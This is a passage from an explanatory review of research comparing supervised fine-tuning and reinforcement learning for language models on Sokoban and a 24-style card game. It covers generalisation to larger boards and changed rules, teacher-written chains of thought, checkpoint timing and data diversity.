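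Choosing checkpoints by average score may also have favoured answer-only training. The answer-only models scored zero on renamed moves at their chosen checkpoints, so in practice their average depended on ordinary boards and the three harder kinds. The chain-of-thought models' average also included nonzero scores on renamed moves, so their best checkpoint overall was not necessarily their best for large boards.

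In answer-only training, varied prompts lowered five of the six scores on harder boards, and Llama's success rate with two boxes fell from 30% to 18%. Combined with chains of thought, they lowered none of the scores and raised Qwen's success rate on the larger one-box board by 21 percentage points. An answer-only model has to find the move and look up its name in a single step, whereas a model that reasons can first choose to go up and then find the name for that move in the prompt. This could explain why varied names didn't harm the reasoning models, but not why they helped so much.

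### Why writing can help

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Using the estimate with which Chu and colleagues compared computation, a model with seven billion parameters performs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, whether the puzzle is small or large. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, it performs about 1,000 times as many operations. It can also use each written result in the next step, so the number of successive steps can exceed the number of layers.

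Take the hand 14, 2, 3, 4. A short written search might go like this:

- 14 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 23, which is one short.
- Keep the 14. The other three cards must then make 24 − 14 = 10.
- 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, which is no good, but 4 × 3 − 2 = 10.
- So 14 + 4 × 3 − 2 = 24.

If the hand also contains a 6, the same method needs one more round. After setting aside the 14 and deciding to subtract the 2, the model has to make 12 from 3, 4 and 6. Adding them gives 13, but 4 × (6 − 3) gives 12, so the answer is 14 + 4 × (6 − 3) − 2.

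An answer-only model can't try a formula and reject it, because it has to start writing its final formula as soon as it has copied the cards and their values into the JSON answer. The example also suggests why the gain was so large for numbers from 14 to 19. No card in training had the value 14, but the model could already subtract before fine-tuning, and one subtraction leaves the problem of making 10 from 2, 3 and 4, which are all familiar.

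In Sokoban, the program draws the new board after each move, so an answer-only model never has to keep track of where the box has gone. This may be why answer-only Qwen still solved 64% of the larger one-box boards but none of the five-card hands, where it had to produce the whole solution at once.

Xie and colleagues found signs that larger puzzles require more of a model's layers. They gave true and false statements about knights-and-knaves puzzles to Llama models that had been fine-tuned only on the answers to such puzzles. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the true statements from the false ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer. The classifier was almost perfect by the 14th or 15th layer, but it reached 85% accuracy at a later layer when the puzzle had more people. Because the number of layers is fixed, a model that answers without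 writing out its reasoning can handle larger puzzles this way only up to a limit.

Reasoning can greatly improve a single model's results. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on 100 mazes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 15% with reasoning switched off and 92% with a low reasoning setting. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 6% to 2% when it reasoned. Writing out more reasoning does little for a model that fails for another reason, perhaps because it misreads the maze.

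### Why five cards stay hard

The highest share of five-card hands solved in Lin and colleagues' experiments was 37%, by Llama after a warm start and RL.

The model can write a longer search for a larger problem, but the number of possible formulas grows much faster. Once the model in the example has set aside one card, three remaining cards allow 3! × 4² × 2 = 192 formulas, and four remaining cards allow 7,680. Lin and colleagues' training settings limit a response to 7,000 tokens. If trying a formula takes about ten tokens, a response has room for some 700 attempts. That is 9% of the formulas for a four-card hand and less than 0.2% of those for a five-card hand. The model therefore needs good ways to choose which formulas to try, such as working back from 24. Practice on four cards teaches some of these, but evidently not enough.

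### Where the reasoning came from

People did not write the chains of thought. Lin and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a newer model than the two they were testing, and trained it by RL on each game. This teacher then wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, and Lin and colleagues kept the correct ones as SFT examples. (The teacher's RL training also complicates any claim that SFT alone produced the result.)

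The chain-of-thought data therefore differ from the answer-only data in more than the presence of reasoning. If Lin and colleagues kept every correct response, a prompt could appear with up to 16 different answers, whereas the answer-only data had one answer per prompt. The chain-of-thought data also exclude prompts that the teacher failed all 16 times. A useful control would train a model on only the final answers from these responses. If that model also did well on larger puzzles, the variety of answers would explain some of the chain-of-thought model's success.

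Checking the answer filters bad reasoning much better in General Points than in Sokoban. A formula that makes 24 is unlikely to be a lucky guess. In Sokoban each response is a single move, and it presumably counts as correct if it matches the search program's move, as in the RL reward. A teacher guessing among the four moves would be right a quarter of the time, so the chance of at least one correct response in 16 would be

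$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{16}\approx 0.99$$

The RL-trained teacher was surely much better than that, but the filter would let through a good move with a faulty explanation.

Faulty explanations may do less damage than expected. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on chains of thought in which they had either shuffled the steps or replaced one with a step from another puzzle. Even when every example was altered, accuracy on new puzzles improved during training, though more slowly and to a lower level than with sound reasoning. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the correct final answers, or from the extra computation the model can do while writing out steps.

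The results table doesn't include the teacher's score. Qwen solved 40% of the 10×10 boards with two boxes. If the teacher solved 45% of them, Qwen would have learned nearly everything the teacher could pass on, but if the teacher solved 90%, much of the skill would have been lost in copying.

### Does size transfer in other puzzles?

Xie and colleagues had already tested transfer across sizes in 2024 by fine-tuning models on knights-and-knaves puzzles with a fixed number of people, from two to eight, and testing them on puzzles with the other numbers. Training on any size generally improved accuracy on every other size, even when the models were trained on answers alone. The gains were larger on puzzles with up to six people than on those with seven or eight.

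After fine-tuning on only the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new puzzles of that size, up from almost none, and about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. Transfer from hard puzzles to easier ones is less demanding than the transfer from small boards to large ones in Sokoban.

With that much data, models trained on chains of thought generally did better than models trained on answers alone, but there were exceptions. On two-person puzzles, the GPT-4o-mini model trained on chains of thought sometimes kept listing assumptions and contradictions without reaching a conclusion. Llama3-8B learned poorly from chains of thought when it had 1,000 examples or fewer.

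A small student experiment on adding long numbers got the opposite result to Lin and colleagues. The models had 135 million and 360 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of Qwen2.5-7B. The smaller was trained on numbers of up to four digits and tested on up to seven, and the larger was trained on up to ten and tested on up to 20. After training on column-by-column addition, both did well on lengths they had seen, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers, where models trained on answers alone did much better.

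In its written work for 211367 + 637560, the smaller model added the last two columns correctly, skipped the next two and added the remaining two. It wrote four steps for a six-digit sum, and four was the most it had been trained on. It had learned to add digits and carry, but not to continue through every column.

Written reasoning therefore helps with larger problems only if the model can extend the procedure beyond the lengths it was trained on. Lin and colleagues' models were much larger and had been pre-trained on a great deal of reasoning of all lengths. Their examples also came from a model's own searches, which varied in length, whereas the addition examples followed one rigid template.

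A model can learn to reason in a way that works only on puzzles of the size it trained on. In *Thinking by Doing*, Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an eight-billion-parameter model on 7×7 Sokoban boards with two boxes. In one version of the training, the model reasoned and then wrote a complete plan without seeing the board change. It solved 49% of new boards of the same kind, but only 2.3% of 10×10 boards with two boxes and 0.4% of 7×7 boards with three.

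In another version, the model could make some moves during training, see the result and continue. In the tests it had to write the whole plan in one reply, like the first model, yet it solved between 41% and 47% of the harder boards. Shu and colleagues then reduced the reward for moves that changed nothing and gradually cut the number of turns, which raised success to 53% on the larger boards and 50% with three boxes. All these models reasoned in writing, so the difference seems to come from how accurately they had learned what each move does. Without feedback, a model can practise while wrong about where things are on the board.

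### What happens when the solution is very long?

In SokoBench, Monti and colleagues used straight corridors to separate length from every other kind of difficulty. They tested three reasoning models that had not been fine-tuned on Sokoban (DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5-mini) on 20 corridor lengths in four orientations, with eight attempts at each. Success fell quickly beyond 25 to 30 moves and was close to zero in the longest corridors.

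In correct answers, each extra square added between 30 and 51 tokens of reasoning, so a corridor of 100 squares should take a few thousand tokens, well under the token limit. In long corridors the models often reached the limit anyway, because they got stuck repeating the same move or thought.

An experiment with an outside tool supports the suggestion that the models lose count. Monti and colleagues had GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and pass the description to a solver that doesn't make mistakes. Accuracy improved only modestly. The description contained a syntax error in only seven of 320 runs. Far more often, it was valid but gave the corridor the wrong length, so the solver returned a correct plan for a different puzzle.

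In the preprint, Monti and colleagues suggest "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the abstract of the journal version, they instead describe errors that build up and that a model can't undo while writing its answer in a single pass. The later wording is easier to defend, because other models do much better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) gives results without a solver for corridors of 90 to 100 squares. The last column uses Monti and colleagues' formula for the build-up of errors, with a corridor of 95 squares, to estimate how often each model makes an error.

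| Model | Success | Implied chance of a slip per square |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (from Monti and colleagues) | 13% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 0.3% |

On this estimate, a model only has to improve from about one mistake in 50 squares to about one in 400 to go from near-certain failure to fairly reliable success, so a gradual gain in accuracy can look like a sudden new ability to plan.

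These scores may be unreliable because *End-to-end PDDL Planning* uses GPT-5-mini to judge whether a plan matches the correct one. Comparing two strings of more than 90 identical moves requires counting them, which GPT-5-mini does poorly. The paper acknowledges the general risk that a judge may be unable to solve the task it is marking.

### How well do frontier models play Sokoban?

The models rank quite differently on real Sokoban boards. In November 2025, Shu and colleagues gave several commercial models 256 puzzles of each kind and asked for a complete plan in one reply.

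| Model | 7×7, two boxes | 10×10, two boxes | 7×7, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 91% | 88% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 83% | 69% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 35% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 was far behind the Gemini Flash models in the corridors, but here it was far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Corridors mainly test counting, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of whether it can avoid trapping a box.

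Shu and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-5 on Sokoban, but it solved 91% of 10×10 boards with two boxes, even though it had to plan every move in advance. Lin and colleagues' best model, which chose one move at a time, solved 40% of boards of the same size with two boxes. The boards and move limits differ, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. But the fine-tuned models' low scores reflect their small size and narrow training, not a general limit on how well language models can play Sokoban.

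Wizwand's leaderboard *Task Performance on Sokoban* (2026) listed success rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 39% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026. Both are well below GPT-5's scores from half a year earlier, perhaps because of differences in set-up.

Evidence on the models of autumn 2026 comes from related puzzles. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (October 2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 100% for carrying out their plans without tools or feedback. The prompt asked for the shortest plan, but theirs were on average 8 to 13 moves too long. SokoBench's exact-match scoring would have marked many of these working plans wrong.

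Results like these go out of date quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles in any of its three benchmarks. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of very hard sudokus and 26% of a sample of hard mazes.

Even the strongest models do much worse on harder tasks. *MindTopo* (September 2026) tests reasoning about how shapes connect and enclose one another. GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of its easy planning tasks and 18% of the hard ones. This drop isn't evidence of poor out-of-distribution generalisation in the sense that Lin and colleagues test, because no one fixed the size of the puzzles GPT-6 Astra trained on. The drop may only reflect the greater difficulty of the tasks, which could also explain part of the drop in the fine-tuned models.

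## Is the comparison between SFT and RL fair?

Chu and colleagues found that RL did better than SFT, while Lin and colleagues found the reverse on the same card game. Both studies compared whole training recipes, which differed in more than the choice between SFT and RL.

| | Chu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues, best SFT recipe against RL |
|---|---|---|
| Held equal | Starting checkpoint and computation | Base model and game |
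| Written reasoning | Neither method | Both methods |
| Instructions in training | Fixed for both | Varied for SFT, not stated for RL |
| Retries with feedback | RL only | Neither method |
| Source of the SFT answers | A solver program | A model trained with RL |

Chu and colleagues' comparison is the cleaner of the two, but it uses a weak form of SFT, and only the RL model was trained with the retries that the test allowed.

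### The RL runs that lost to SFT

Lin and colleagues gave SFT much better data. The table compares SFT on varied prompts and chains of thought with RL after a warm start.

| Test | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL | Llama, SFT | Llama, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, training version | 100% | 90% | 99% | 43% |
| Moves named with letters | 97% | 76% | 95% | 18% |
| Moves named with numbers | 98% | 69% | 95% | 28% |
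| Moves named with random symbols | 100% | 55% | 99% | 10% |
| 10×10, one box | 74% | 34% | 67% | 18% |
| 6×6, two boxes | 58% | 36% | 58% | 5% |
| 10×10, two boxes | 40% | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| General Points, training version | 96% | 93% | 97% | 92% |
| Face cards worth 5 | 93% | 80% | 93% | 87% |
| Face cards worth 7 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 83% |
| Face cards worth 12 | 90% | 82% | 90% | 72% |
| Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | 89% | 80% | 89% | 76% |
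| A number from 14 to 19 | 84% | 69% | 82% | 65% |
| Five cards | 29% | 22% | 23% | 37% |

SFT wins 27 of these 28 comparisons. This is good evidence that SFT can generalise well in both games, but weaker evidence that it generalises better than RL.

Part of SFT's lead may come from the varied prompts. Lin and colleagues do not say whether the RL prompts varied too. If they did not, it is fairer to compare RL with SFT on chains of thought with the usual prompt. This version of SFT still beats RL in 25 of the 28 comparisons, but it has no consistent lead on Qwen when the moves have new names. Qwen's RL model solved 76% of boards with letters, 69% with numbers and 55% with random symbols, against 73%, 80% and 22% for SFT. RL may therefore have preserved Qwen's tendency to follow the instructions at least as well as SFT with the usual prompt did.

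The reward in Sokoban is a more serious problem. It gives 1 for the search program's next move and 0.1 for any other move in the right format, whether or not the model goes on to solve the board. If the model always uses the right format and gives the program's move a probability of $p$, its expected reward is

$$1\times p + 0.1\times(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.9p$$

Answer-only SFT minimises $-\ln p$ for the same move. Both objectives are optimal when $p$ is 1, so RL in this version is largely another way to imitate the search program, although the model generates its own reasoning.

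The reward is also the same for a wasted step and a push that traps the box. This experiment does not test RL's usual advantage, which is that it can reward any route to the goal.

Llama's Sokoban run also went poorly, reaching only 43% on the training version, where answer-only SFT had reached 92%. Its low scores on harder boards are therefore weak evidence about generalisation, because the model had not learned the original game well. The warm start used ten updates in batches of 128, or at most 1,280 examples. Lin and colleagues do not report Llama's score after the warm start, so it is unclear how much RL added.

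Qwen learned the training version much better, but after RL it solved only 34% of the larger one-box boards, compared with 64% after answer-only SFT. A better reward or different settings might have changed this result. The paper lists only one RL configuration, so readers can't tell how hard Lin and colleagues tried to find a good one.

### Copying what RL has learned

The SFT data in the winning recipe came from an RL-trained teacher, Qwen3-8B. The comparison is therefore between RL applied directly to an older model and SFT on the outputs of a newer model that had already been trained with RL. SFT's success may show that a model can copy what another model gained from RL.

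The teacher also had skills of its own, because its developers had pre-trained it on a great deal of reasoning and trained it further on the output of stronger models. The SFT students learned from its solutions for the whole run, while the RL students saw them only during the warm start. Running SFT on solutions that Qwen3-8B produced before its RL training would help separate these effects. If students trained this way did just as well, the teacher's RL would have mattered little.

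RL's only win is on five-card hands, where Llama solved 37% after RL and 23% after SFT. Llama may have learned methods from searching for its own solutions that the teacher's solutions did not contain. But Qwen did better on these hands after SFT, and chance could explain a single win among 28 comparisons. If the test had 100 hands, the 14-point difference would have a standard error of about 6.

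Lin and colleagues defend SFT mainly on practical grounds. They argue that it is cheaper and more stable than RL and does not depend on exploration (finding good answers by trial and error). Llama's failed Sokoban run supports this argument. The failure makes the comparison a poor test of RL at its best, but someone choosing a training method has reason to care how often runs fail.

The argument about compute is less convincing, because the paper gives no figures for it and the SFT recipe includes training the teacher with RL. The teacher also generated 16 responses to every prompt, about 64,000 in total for Sokoban and 160,000 for General Points. This computation is easier to justify if many students learn from the same data. If only one model is trained, SFT still requires exploration, but the teacher does it.

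### Several correct answers to one question

RL may also have a real advantage, partly because many hands have several correct formulas and SFT lowers the probability of every formula except the one in the example.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, analyse this effect in a simple classifier, where each answer has several equally correct wordings. The classifier gives every wording a score and turns the scores into probabilities. For one prompt, the updates change the score of a wording $a$ in proportion to

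$$\text{SFT: } \mathbf{1}[a=a^*]-\pi(a) \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } \pi(a)\left(R(a)-\bar R\right)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]$ is 1 for the reference wording and 0 for all others. $R(a)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\bar R$ is the model's current expected reward. The hand 5, 4, 10, 7 can illustrate the difference if each correct formula counts as one wording and all wrong formulas together count as another.

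| Answer | Current probability | Change in score, SFT | Change in score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7 − 5) × 10 + 4, the reference | 0.3 | +0.70 | +0.12 |
| 4 + 10 × (7 − 5), also correct | 0.3 | −0.30 | +0.12 |
| Wrong formulas | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

SFT and RL both favour the correct formulas overall, by 0.40 and 0.24 respectively. But SFT also teaches the model to prefer one of two equally good formulas, while RL does not.

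This preference can cause errors elsewhere. If SFT makes the classifier strongly favour one wording of "yes", that wording may outscore every wording of "no", even when the right answer is no. Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen even if every training example is correct. They start with a classifier that makes no mistakes on an old task and has no preference between wordings. For a limited period of training on a new task, SFT causes errors on both tasks, while RL causes none.

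The proof requires that the new prompts differ on average from a neutral prompt and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. It also covers only a linear classifier with two possible answers, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how much it matters in a language model.

The effect disappears in this classifier if the teacher uses all correct wordings equally often, which suggests that changing the training data could help. A solver can list every correct formula for a hand, so researchers could choose one at random each time the hand appears in training. If SFT then generalised better with the rule for face cards unchanged, training on a single stored answer per hand would be part of the problem.

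This mechanism is less useful for explaining why models ignored new names for the moves, which a fixed prompt explains better. In the usual version of Sokoban, "Up" is the only accepted name for that move, so SFT does not suppress another correct name.

### Staying close to the original model

Another possible advantage of RL is that the model trains on its own answers and so changes less. According to Liang and colleagues' summary of *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), RL tends towards the solution to a new task that is closest to the original model in KL divergence.

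Suppose a model gives one correct formula a probability of 0.3, another 0.1 and wrong formulas a total of 0.6. The closest model that is always right keeps the two correct formulas in the same proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. Its KL divergence from the original is $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92. If SFT always uses the rarer formula as its reference and the model learns it perfectly, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.30. Both models solve the hand every time, but the one trained with SFT has moved further from the original than necessary.

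Shenfeld and colleagues also tested retention on a task where each image of a handwritten digit had several equally correct labels. Two SFT models, trained on different mixes of correct labels, retained less of their old skill than the RL model. A third SFT model, trained on the mix that minimised KL divergence from the original model, retained at least as much as the RL model. A good choice of correct labels can therefore close the retention gap between SFT and RL.

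The update formulas suggest why RL makes smaller changes. The RL change to an answer's score includes the factor $\pi(a)$, so an answer with a probability of 0.001 gets an update of at most 0.001. If the same answer is the SFT reference, it gets an update of 0.999. The same factor that helps RL preserve the model's existing behaviour also makes it slow to learn a solution that the model almost never produces.

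The two games give mixed evidence on whether staying close to the starting model helps. Lin and colleagues tried KL and L2 penalties because earlier work had found that RL changes a model less than SFT does, but the penalties helped much less than varied prompts did. Their comparison of SFT with RL can't isolate the effect of training on the model's own answers, because the RL runs also used a learning rate ten times lower, which may itself have kept the models closer to their starting point.

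Lu and colleagues propose a different explanation, that RL in effect selects training examples of medium difficulty. GRPO learns from a question only if its rewards differ within a group of answers. If a model solves a hand with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

This is over 99% when $p$ is 0.5, but about 8% when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. Very easy and very hard hands therefore have little influence on RL, whereas SFT trains on all of them. Researchers can give SFT the same advantage by selecting its examples, as Lu and colleagues did.

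### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Hou and colleagues tested how much of RL's advantage comes from the amount and source of its data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other benchmarks. During RL, the model wrote eight answers to each problem. Earlier comparisons had often given SFT only one answer per problem, so Hou and colleagues increased the SFT data in stages.

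| SFT data | Approximate number of examples | Result on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem | 15,000 | Clearly worse than RL |
| As many correct answers to each problem as in RL | 39,000 | Slightly worse than RL |
| As many answers as in RL, including wrong ones | 138,000 | About the same as RL |
| The same number, from a mix of two models | 138,000 | Better than RL |

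A large part of the gap therefore came from the data. Hou and colleagues say a further experiment rules out extra computation as the explanation.

Most of the 138,000 answers were wrong, yet adding them helped, perhaps because they contained correct intermediate steps. The same benefit could occur in General Points only if the answers included written reasoning, because a wrong formula on its own has no useful steps to learn from.

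With one answer per problem, SFT also generalised better when the answers came from the RL-trained version of the same model than when they came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. This fits the idea that a model learns best from answers close to its own. But this SFT recipe, like Lin and colleagues', needs an RL run first. Its success therefore doesn't show that developers can do without RL, though it is evidence against the claim that the SFT loss itself prevents generalisation.

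The claim that SFT can beat RL is less secure than the claim that SFT can match it. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT on the best data mix scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5, effectively a tie. The best share of data from the RL-trained model was 90% in the large experiment with the first model and 50% with the second. Hou and colleagues identified these mixes by their test results, so they were comparing the best of several SFT runs with a single RL result.

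Some of the gap they set out to explain may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2 and the RL model 45.7. SFT on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. This suggests that the model often failed to answer in a form the scoring program could read. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for about three of the ten points that RL added to the average across the twelve benchmarks. On a planning test, however, SFT on the RL-trained model's answers scored 58.0 and RL scored 50.1.

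Hou and colleagues think that more data helps because it includes rarer solution methods. They used another language model to label the methods in the training answers and identified 138. Larger data sets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on these sets used rare methods more often and solved more test questions that way. In General Points, for example, 1, 2, 3 and 4 make 24 as (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 or as (1 + 3) × (2 + 4). If the training data include only the first method, the model may fail on a later hand that needs the second.

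They also analyse a small mathematical model in which each question has $K$ correct answers and a changed test accepts only one of them. RL learns all the answers equally and passes the test. SFT passes if the required answer makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers to that question. Since these shares add up to 1, at most $\log K$ answers can meet this condition, or about four when $K = 100$. More data can therefore help SFT pass with more of the answers, but this guarantee can never cover all $K$.

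Both this analysis and the one by Liang and colleagues calculate RL's expected reward exactly, over all possible answers, so the RL model never has to find a correct answer by chance. Finding one was the hardest part of the actual games for the weaker models. Both analyses therefore leave out one of RL's main practical disadvantages.

### How the SFT stage changes the RL result

An RL result also depends on the SFT that comes before it. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, kept the amount of SFT and the RL training the same and changed only which correct solutions the model saw during SFT. One of their experiments used Sokoban and the open model OLMo3-7B.

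Two training sets of 86,792 solutions each came from the same pool of correct Sokoban solutions. A program described each solution by how its reasoning worked through the board and handled the boxes, for example by starting from the target or checking for positions where a box would be stuck. The diverse set contained solutions spread across these approaches, while the similar set contained those closest to the average. The models trained on the two sets then had 75 steps of GRPO on the same 10,591 boards, with a reward only for solving the board.

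On 500 new boards, the model that began with diverse solutions solved 53.6% and the other solved 31.4%. This gap of 111 boards is too large to attribute to the choice of test boards, but each model had only one training run, so it could still reflect chance differences between runs. A board counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded, so these figures are not comparable with Lin and colleagues' success rates. The gap was smaller with fewer attempts.

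The similar set was also deliberately narrow, so the experiment shows that variety matters, but it doesn't show that ordinary data selection loses 22 points. On three public collections of reasoning data, the diverse selection improved average scores by 1.2% to 10.8% compared with other selection methods, including random choice.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied solutions help because the model succeeds at least occasionally on more problems, which gives GRPO more to learn from. Before RL, a model trained on diverse solutions from mathematics and three other fields had both successes and failures on 54.7% of 64 mathematics problems, compared with 46.9% for a model trained on solutions that were similar to each other. The difference is only five problems, so it supports the explanation weakly.

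In another of their experiments, they used RL to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a collection of logic puzzles. Given 64 attempts per puzzle, the model solved 12.8% of the puzzles after RL alone, 28.0% when SFT on one teacher's solutions came first, and 35.2% when the same number of solutions came from twelve teachers. The gains from adding SFT were larger than many of the gaps between SFT and RL in General Points. Lin and colleagues tried only one short warm start for each RL run, and a longer or more varied one might have narrowed SFT's lead.

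## Does the answer depend on when in training the model is tested?

Most of the studies so far compare one SFT checkpoint with one RL checkpoint. Jin and colleagues tested General Points models throughout SFT and started RL from many of the checkpoints, using the same change of card values as Chu and colleagues. Llama's success under the new values peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then declined, while its success under the old values kept rising. Qwen's success under the new values peaked at checkpoint 120 of 800.

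### The early peak

Much of the early rise comes from learning the JSON answer format, which the model needs to score at all. The table shows one run, presumably Llama's, up to its peak. The model had up to six attempts at each hand.

| Checkpoint | Hands solved, new values | Attempts in an illegal format | Loss, new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 80% | 1.54 |
| 30 | 10.3% | 1% | 0.43 |
| 50 | 12.4% | 0.1% | 0.69 |
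| 100 | 17.1% | 0% | 0.72 |
| 140 | 17.5% | 0% | 0.77 |

The model had mastered the format by checkpoint 50. Jin and colleagues attribute the further rise to better arithmetic, though it amounts to only 12 more hands out of 234.

The decline is larger in another of their SFT runs, where success under the new values fell from 16.2% at checkpoint 100 to 4.7% at checkpoint 1,200, while success under the old values rose from 24.8% to 76.1%. The 3.4% that Chu and colleagues reported for SFT looks like the low end of such a decline. Their RL model reached 15.0% with five attempts per hand, slightly less than the early SFT peak in the table.

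The same thing happened in the navigation task and in a third task, where the models learned to find the rank of a matrix and were then tested on computing a determinant. For both models and all three tasks, at least one SFT checkpoint did better on the changed version than the final RL model. SFT performance on the changed version peaked as early as checkpoint 45 and as late as checkpoint 650.

This comparison somewhat favours SFT because it uses test scores to pick the best of many SFT checkpoints. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), checkpoints chosen on one half of a test set beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other. This selection effect is too small to explain the decline in General Points, but a narrow win for the SFT peak over RL could be luck.

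The peak is also well below the 86% that Lin and colleagues' models reached after SFT on chains of thought, so including chains of thought matters far more here than stopping training at the right moment.

### Why the loss gives no warning

The usual sign of too much training is overfitting, where the loss keeps falling on the training examples but starts to rise on new examples from the same source. Developers stop training when they see that rise. In General Points, the loss on new examples never rises, because the model keeps getting better at new hands under the old rule. Jin and colleagues call the hidden decline in out-of-distribution performance "OOD forgetting" to distinguish it from overfitting.

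Even the loss under the new rule would be a poor way to choose a checkpoint. It was lowest at checkpoint 30, when the model solved 10.3% of hands, and it rose while the success rate climbed to 17.5%. To find the checkpoint with the highest success rate, developers have to score complete answers under the new rule, so they need to know in advance what will change.

Loss and success can rise together. According to Jin and colleagues, the model increasingly misreads the face cards, which makes the correct answer very improbable on those hands, but its arithmetic improves on the hands it reads correctly. Suppose the model first gives the correct answer a probability of 10% on each of two hands. Later it gives 40% on the hand it reads correctly and 0.1% on the hand it misreads. Average success doubles to about 20%, but average loss rises from 2.30 to 3.91, because the loss is the negative logarithm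 of the probability, which increases steeply as the probability approaches zero.

The error counts for the run in the table do not fit this explanation well. If the model counted a king as 10, its formula should contain a number that is not in the hand, but the share of attempts with this error stayed between 3% and 8% from checkpoint 50 to checkpoint 140, with no upward trend. The loss could also have risen because the model put more probability on correct formulas other than the reference one.

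If the counts are right, at its early peak the model nearly always used the new card values and failed at the arithmetic. That agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that models follow new instructions early in training and stop later.

### What RL restores

When Jin and colleagues started RL from different Llama checkpoints, it improved success under the new values only if it began between about checkpoints 420 and 1,200. They repeated the experiment with Qwen and GRPO at 16 checkpoints, including these:

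| SFT checkpoint | Old values, before RL | New values, before RL | New values, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.09% | 19.67% | 16.67% |
| 400 | 32.48% | 15.38% | 16.67% |
| 800 | 46.58% | 14.10% | 19.67% |
| 1,100 | 57.26% | 13.68% | 16.24% |
| 1,300 | 60.70% | 17.95% | 8.55% |
| 1,600 | 67.52% | 12.82% | 9.83% |

RL raised the score under the new values at all eight checkpoints from 400 to 1,100 and lowered it at the other eight. Its best result, from checkpoint 800, only equalled what SFT had achieved at checkpoint 100. The gain at checkpoint 800 is just 13 hands, so the eight consecutive gains are better evidence than any single row.

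At checkpoint 1,600, RL raised success under the old values from 67.52% to 73.08% and lowered it under the new ones. People usually attribute this pattern to SFT. It makes sense that RL produced it here, because the reward still follows the old rule.

The Qwen results have two weaknesses. First, success under the new values declined unevenly during SFT, falling to 11.97% at checkpoint 900 and returning to 17.95% by checkpoint 1,300 without any RL. Second, eight of the 16 scores for the old values after RL are exactly 1.025 times the scores before RL and don't correspond to a whole number of the 234 hands, so they look calculated rather than measured. The scores under the new values don't have this problem.

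Jin and colleagues attribute the limited window in which RL helps to the mix of rewards. They estimate that RL gets a good balance of successes and failures when the SFT model solves roughly 40% to 80% of ordinary hands. This is plausible for Llama but fits Qwen poorly. RL helped Qwen at checkpoints 400 to 700, where it solved only 32% to 35% of ordinary hands, below that range, and hurt it from 1,200 onwards, where it solved 61% to 68%, within the range. A balanced reward may help the model learn the training version without helping it generalise.

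Other work also finds that late SFT checkpoints are poor starting points for RL, but differs on how early to start. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), RL eventually collapsed when it started after one or 16 passes through the SFT data, and starting after eight passes worked better. Before RL, the model with 16 passes had a higher success rate on first attempts. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to click on the right part of a screen, got its best out-of-distribution results by switching to RL after only 100 steps of SFT. No checkpoint from the runs that switched after 900 steps matched the early runs' peaks, though switching early lowered scores on the training version by 3 or 4 points.

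Skipping SFT altogether can be worse. After Jin and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 400 steps of GRPO and no SFT, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 33.9 to 15.2 and a safety score from 74.5 to 6.5.

### Rotated directions inside the model

To find out what changes inside the model, Jin and colleagues took apart its parameter matrices, the large tables of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. Mathematicians can write any such matrix $W$ as

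$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

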